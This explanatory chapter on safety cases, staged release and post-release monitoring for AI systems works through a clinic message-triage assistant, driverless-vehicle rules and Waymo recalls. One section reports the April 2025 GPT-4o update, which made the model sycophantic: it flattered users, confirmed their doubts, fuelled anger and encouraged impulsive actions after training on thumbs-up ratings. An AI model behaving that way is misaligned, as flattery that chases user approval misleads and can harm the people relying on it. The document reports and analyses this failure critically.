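The effect on the nurses' attention is a bigger worry. About 4,985 urgent messages a year now reach a nurse, but they arrive among many more false alarms, and people who open too many false alarms start to skim them. The clinics' limit is 20 missed messages a year, and the redesigned system already misses 15. If busier nurses overlooked six urgent messages a year, about one in 800, the clinics would exceed the limit, assuming that an overlooked message is as dangerous as a missorted one. Testing the software would not detect the overlooked messages, because its miss rate would still be 0.3%.

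The developer should treat this as a new hazard and go through the same order again. It can reduce the number of alerts by testing the list on old messages and removing phrases that cause many false alarms but find few emergencies. It can put uncertain messages in a separate queue with its own nurse, so that they don't delay the response to a patient who has clearly described a heart attack. It can also alert a second nurse if any message remains unopened after 20 minutes. After making these changes, it can remind nurses to stay alert.

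Each of these changes can affect the miss rate, so the developer has to estimate it again, including separately for patients writing in a second language. A list written by English-speaking doctors may contain "numb arm" but not the phrase a Polish speaker would use. The list could then reduce the overall miss rate to 0.3% while barely reducing it for the patients the original assistant served worst.

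## Deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

The developer estimates that the redesigned assistant would cause 0.75 serious harms a year, below the limit of one. Before the clinics switch it on, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for that estimate is good enough. Developers in many industries set out such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* dates the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted them, as have people responsible for the safety of high-rise buildings.

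### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim. For the clinics, the claim could be that missed and delayed messages cause no more than one serious harm a year on average, under the conditions in the written description. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, and records the reasons to doubt each one.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
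| The software delivers every message in full | A formal proof about the software | The proof may rest on an inaccurate model of the software |
| The system misses at most 0.4% of urgent messages | A test on messages that doctors have rechecked | Patients may write differently by the time of release |
| One missed urgent message in 20 leads to serious harm | Records of patients whose messages nurses missed | The assistant may miss more dangerous cases than nurses did |
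| A nurse opens every urgent message within 30 minutes | Records of the urgent queue | The records predate the extra alerts |

The argument is the reasoning for why these claims together support the main one. Writing it out makes a weakness visible. Misses at the full 0.4% would use up the whole limit, so a single harm from an alert that a nurse opened too late would exceed it. Because late alerts can also cause harm, the developer has to show a lower miss rate.

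Developers sometimes leave out the argument that links their evidence to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a safety case for frontier AI that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Test results can show that a model failed certain tasks, but developers still have to argue that a real attack would be at least as hard as those tasks, and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

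In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a specific reason why an argument might fail. The developer can investigate it or explain why it is acceptable. For the third claim in the table, doctors could compare the illnesses in messages the assistant missed with those in messages nurses missed. A reviewer should be suspicious of a safety case that lists no doubts, since its writers probably didn't look for any.

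### Who reviews it and who signs

One company often can't supply the whole safety argument. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes an approval process for automated vehicles in which the manufacturer submits a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submits another for its deployment. The clinics and their developer could divide the work the same way, since the developer knows how the software handles a long message but only the clinics know how many nurses will be on duty on a Sunday night.

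Inside a company, the people who want to release a product should not be the only ones who judge its safety. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires providers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. For the assistant, the product manager might own the risk, a safety engineer might support and monitor the work, and an auditor from outside the team might provide assurance. The company's directors would oversee all of them.

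The person who signs should be able to refuse. A safety engineer who reports to the product manager may find refusing hard a week before a launch. It would be sensible for a director to sign the developer's case and for the clinics' medical director to sign the deployment case, after reading the auditor's objections as well as the summary. Each signature should cover one version of the software and one set of operating conditions, so that a new version needs a new decision.

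### UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's vehicle standards forum made the safety case central to its first rules for driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into their own law.

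According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how this works in the draft of the template. The manufacturer runs a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from development until after sale. Internal and external auditors check this system. The manufacturer then argues in a safety case that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer monitors it, investigates and reports safety problems, and uses the findings to update its hazard analysis. The vehicle must also record safety-related data.

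The draft sets qualitative requirements for driving, for instance that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical limits on performance.

This approach suits an open environment. A manufacturer can prepare for a fixed test, and a car that brakes for a dummy on a track may not brake for a woman pushing a bicycle. But approval then depends heavily on how well the authority examines the argument, and testing remains part of that examination. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an assessor can choose scenarios inside the vehicle's operating conditions, at their boundary or beyond them. One proposal for the guidance would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing. If the driving system had contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

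The rules still have gaps. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan raised a concern about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or trace the cause of a crash. A manufacturer that couldn't locate the fault would struggle to argue that it had fixed it.

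### Arguing towards a wanted answer

Critics object that a safety case starts from its conclusion. A company wants to release a product and then collects reasons why it is safe. The result can be what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites two versions of this criticism from AI researchers. Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers need only one convincing argument, after which they can stop testing.

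Even in industries with long experience, a safety case can miss serious dangers. A British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed dangers they should have found.

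*Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that critics are describing safety cases done badly. In established practice, engineers begin the case early in development, collect evidence about risks as they go, and keep revising it until they retire the system. On this view, Greenblatt's advice to collect evidence is part of the method. The reply describes the method fairly but doesn't show that a company in a hurry will follow it. The Nimrod's safety case was done badly even though it came out of a system with rules, contractors and reviewers.

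Another suggestion is to have a second team write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, for the decision-maker to read alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is sceptical, noting that safety authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Organised opposition still seems worth keeping. A nurse and an engineer could spend a week trying to prove that the clinics' assistant will exceed its limit, and their best objections could go into the column of doubts. This would take little work compared with the testing, and the person who signs would not have to rely on the developer to criticise itself.

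### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, despite a doubt that its own testers had raised. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

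OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

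The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that measure. A reviewer of a safety case could have asked whether the test was independent of the training. The developer should likewise ask whether the clinics' symptom list is independent of the assistant.

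OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding it. As in the UK's examples from Regulation No. 185, the requirement had no matching assessment.

OpenAI released the new version between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although OpenAI responded quickly, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the faulty version reached a very large number of people within a few days.

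Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, so it promised to announce subtle updates.

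Giving testers' impressions more weight will delay some useful updates, because some of their worries will be groundless. A company can limit the delay by turning the worry into a test. OpenAI could have asked the model for its opinion of the same bad business plan twice, once as a user who loved it and once as a user who hated it. If the model had agreed with both, the testers would have had the evidence they lacked.

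### Releasing in stages

A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong decision to release a system by releasing it to a few people first. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how Utah is doing this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatment. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

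If none of the 100 patients in the first stage is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be close to 3% by the rule of three (3 ÷ 100 = 0.03). If all 500 patients are unharmed, the rate could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, a service that later treated 10,000 people would harm about 60 of them.

Even these figures make the AI on its own look safer than the evidence supports. During the first stage, a doctor can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it, so if no patients are harmed, that shows only that the AI and the doctor are safe together. Only the next 400 patients receive prescriptions that no doctor has approved, and even if none of them were harmed, the results would be compatible with a harm rate of about 0.75%. Some side effects also take weeks to appear. The state would learn more from the first 100 patients by counting how often doctors changed the prescription.

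The weekly sample is mainly useful for finding common errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and doctors checked 20 a week (both figures are invented), they would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of finding at least one error in a given week. A serious fault that affected one patient in 1,000 could go undetected for months.

Such small stages are defensible for acne, where the short list of treatments limits how badly an error can hurt someone, but they would be less defensible for heart drugs. An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence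 in Care Delivery* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A total of 250 patients might include only two or three taking a particular kind of drug, whereas 250 renewals in each class with no harm would let the state say that the rate of harm was below about 1.2% for every class.

Utah also uses legal responsibility to encourage care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement lasts 12 months, and all parties must sign any change to the company's safety protocol. It also states that Utah does not endorse the technology and bans advertising that implies an endorsement. The ban is useful because a patient might reasonably assume that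 the state had endorsed it.

The clinics should define their stages by the number of urgent messages handled rather than copy Utah's numbers. Everyone in the acne pilot is asking for the treatment under test, but only one in 200 messages to the clinics is urgent, so the first 100 would probably contain no urgent ones and the first 500 would contain two or three. Nurses could, for example, read the whole routine queue within an hour until the assistant had handled 500 urgent messages, which would take about five weeks. They could then read it twice a day for the next 1,000 urgent messages, and move to the normal schedule only if the misses they had found were within the limit and nobody had found a new kind of failure.

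### What to record and when to stop

After release, the clinics need to record enough to reconstruct what happened to any patient. For each message, the log should contain the original text, the software version, the assistant's label and its confidence, every move between queues, and when a nurse opened it. It should also record who opened it, since one of the clinics' hazards is somebody reading messages without a good reason.

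Such a log won't show which routine messages were really urgent. The redesigned system leaves about 965,000 messages a year in the routine queue, of which 15 are urgent, or one in 64,000. A doctor who reread 1,000 randomly chosen routine messages every week would find fewer than one of these a year on average. The clinics would do better to ask local hospitals, with patients' permission, which patients had come to the emergency department within three days of sending a message that the assistant labelled routine.

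Engineers also track events that tend to come before injuries, because waiting for injuries is a slow way to learn. These events, such as near misses, are called *leading indicators*, while injuries and crashes are *lagging indicators*. European Commission researchers tested some leading indicators for driving on data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. They scored each indicator by how well it separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. For the clinics, leading indicators could include urgent messages that stay unopened for 20 minutes, messages that nurses move out of the routine queue, and patients who write again because nobody has replied.

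*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends looking for early signs that a vehicle no longer responds like the one that passed its assessment, especially after a software update. The clinics' developer could compare each week's labels and confidence scores with those from the release test. Somebody should investigate any sudden change, although it wouldn't prove that the assistant had become more dangerous.

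#### Rules for halting

The clinics should decide in advance which results will make them switch the assistant off. At 15 misses a year, they can expect 1.25 a month. Suppose they switch it off whenever they discover five or more misses in a month. If the miss rate hasn't changed, chance alone will produce a month like that less than 1% of the time, or about once in nine years. If the rate quadruples, they will reach five misses in more than half of all months. These figures assume that the clinics discover every miss. If they discover only half, they need a lower threshold.

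Some events should stop the system the first time they happen. For example, the developer has removed the assistant's permission to take messages out of the urgent queue, so if a message disappears from it, part of the safety case is false and nobody knows what else is wrong. A nurse in charge should be able to order a halt without asking the developer. But if there are no spare staff to sort messages by hand, staff will keep the system running despite the rule on the first busy day.

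### Reporting incidents

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a plan for monitoring them after sale, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

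A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that retrains its assistant every month therefore has to keep the old versions.

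If the assistant counted as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the developer would report injuries under the EU's medical device rules.

Noticing that there is something to report is harder. A patient who has a stroke at the weekend goes to a hospital, where the doctors may never hear about her message to the clinic. The clinic sees an unanswered prescription request, and the developer sees nothing. The Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell the provider about serious incidents they identify, but the clinic can identify this one only if it connects the hospital's record of the stroke with her request.

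Car makers face a similar question about which events to report. The draft guidance for Regulation No. 185 includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed wording under which a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This would prevent minor problems, such as a clumsy lane change, from automatically counting as safety defects. It would also leave much of the judgment to the manufacturer, and the authority would need the manufacturer's data to dispute that judgment.

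Voluntary databases collect incidents that the law doesn't cover. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors rely largely on news reports and public submissions. Developers can search it for hazards they have overlooked, but can't use it to estimate how often those hazards occur. The database doesn't show how many people used each system without trouble, so a popular product may look more dangerous than an unpopular one that fails at a higher rate. Journalists are also more likely to report a car that drives into a flooded street than a message that nobody opened. A company that describes its failures openly will also have more entries than one that doesn't.

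### Waymo's failures in use

Waymo's cars have a very good record on injuries, but driving on public roads has exposed faults that earlier testing did not remove. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update can fix the defect.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the cars could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. Sixteen such collisions happened between 2022 and 2024, and none injured anyone. Waymo had already updated the fleet by the end of 2024, so the recall formally recorded a repair that had been in use for months.

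School buses proved more difficult. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars and said it had updated their software by 17 November. The district reported more violations after that date, and in January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation.

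The danger of a child running out from behind a bus is well known, so Waymo needed evidence that its cars would recognise a stopped bus in all the ways one can appear, not a better list of hazards. The first repair also shows why a company should keep a hazard on its log after releasing an update, until the cars have encountered enough real buses to show that the update works. Cameras on the Austin buses gave the district its own record of violations. Injury statistics would not have revealed the problem, because the cars had not hit any children.

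On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars made more than 7,000 crossings at dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion. The company said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

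Asking a person for confirmation failed as a safeguard because traffic lights went out across much of the city at once, and many cars requested confirmation at the same time. The safeguard is sensible for an occasional broken light, and testing a single car at a single junction would not have revealed the problem. Waymo said it had set its rules for requesting confirmation during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale.

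### When the clinics get busier

The clinics' assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose that two years after release, urgent messages have doubled to 10,000 a year. The software still misses 0.3% of them, and one miss in 20 still leads to serious harm:

serious harms per year = 10,000 × 0.003 × 0.05 = 1.5

The clinics have broken their limit of one, although every test of the software gives the same result as before.

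Counting serious harms would be a poor way to detect this change. The clinics would see two or more in about 17% of years if the average were 0.75 a year, and in about 44% if it were 1.5, so a single year's count could not reliably show that the average had doubled. The number of urgent messages would rise from about 96 a week to 192, which anyone watching the queue would notice within a month. The safety case should therefore state the largest number of urgent messages it covers, which is about 6,670 a year at a miss rate of 0.3%.

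If the limit is exceeded, the clinics should keep the assistant running, add nurses and have them read the routine queue more often while the developer works on the miss rate. If the clinics switched it off, nurses sorting by hand would miss 1% of the urgent messages, or 100 a year, and five patients would suffer serious harm.

Whether the limit should change depends on why the messages doubled. If the clinics merged with a neighbouring group of the same size, each patient would be as safe as before, and two serious harms a year across both groups might be a reasonable new limit. If the same patients had started writing to the clinics instead of calling an ambulance, each of them would be in more danger. The one-in-20 figure would probably also be too low, because more of the missed messages would describe heart attacks and strokes. In either case, the clinics should return to the panel of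 patients that helped set the original limit, rather than let the developer raise it to fit the new total.
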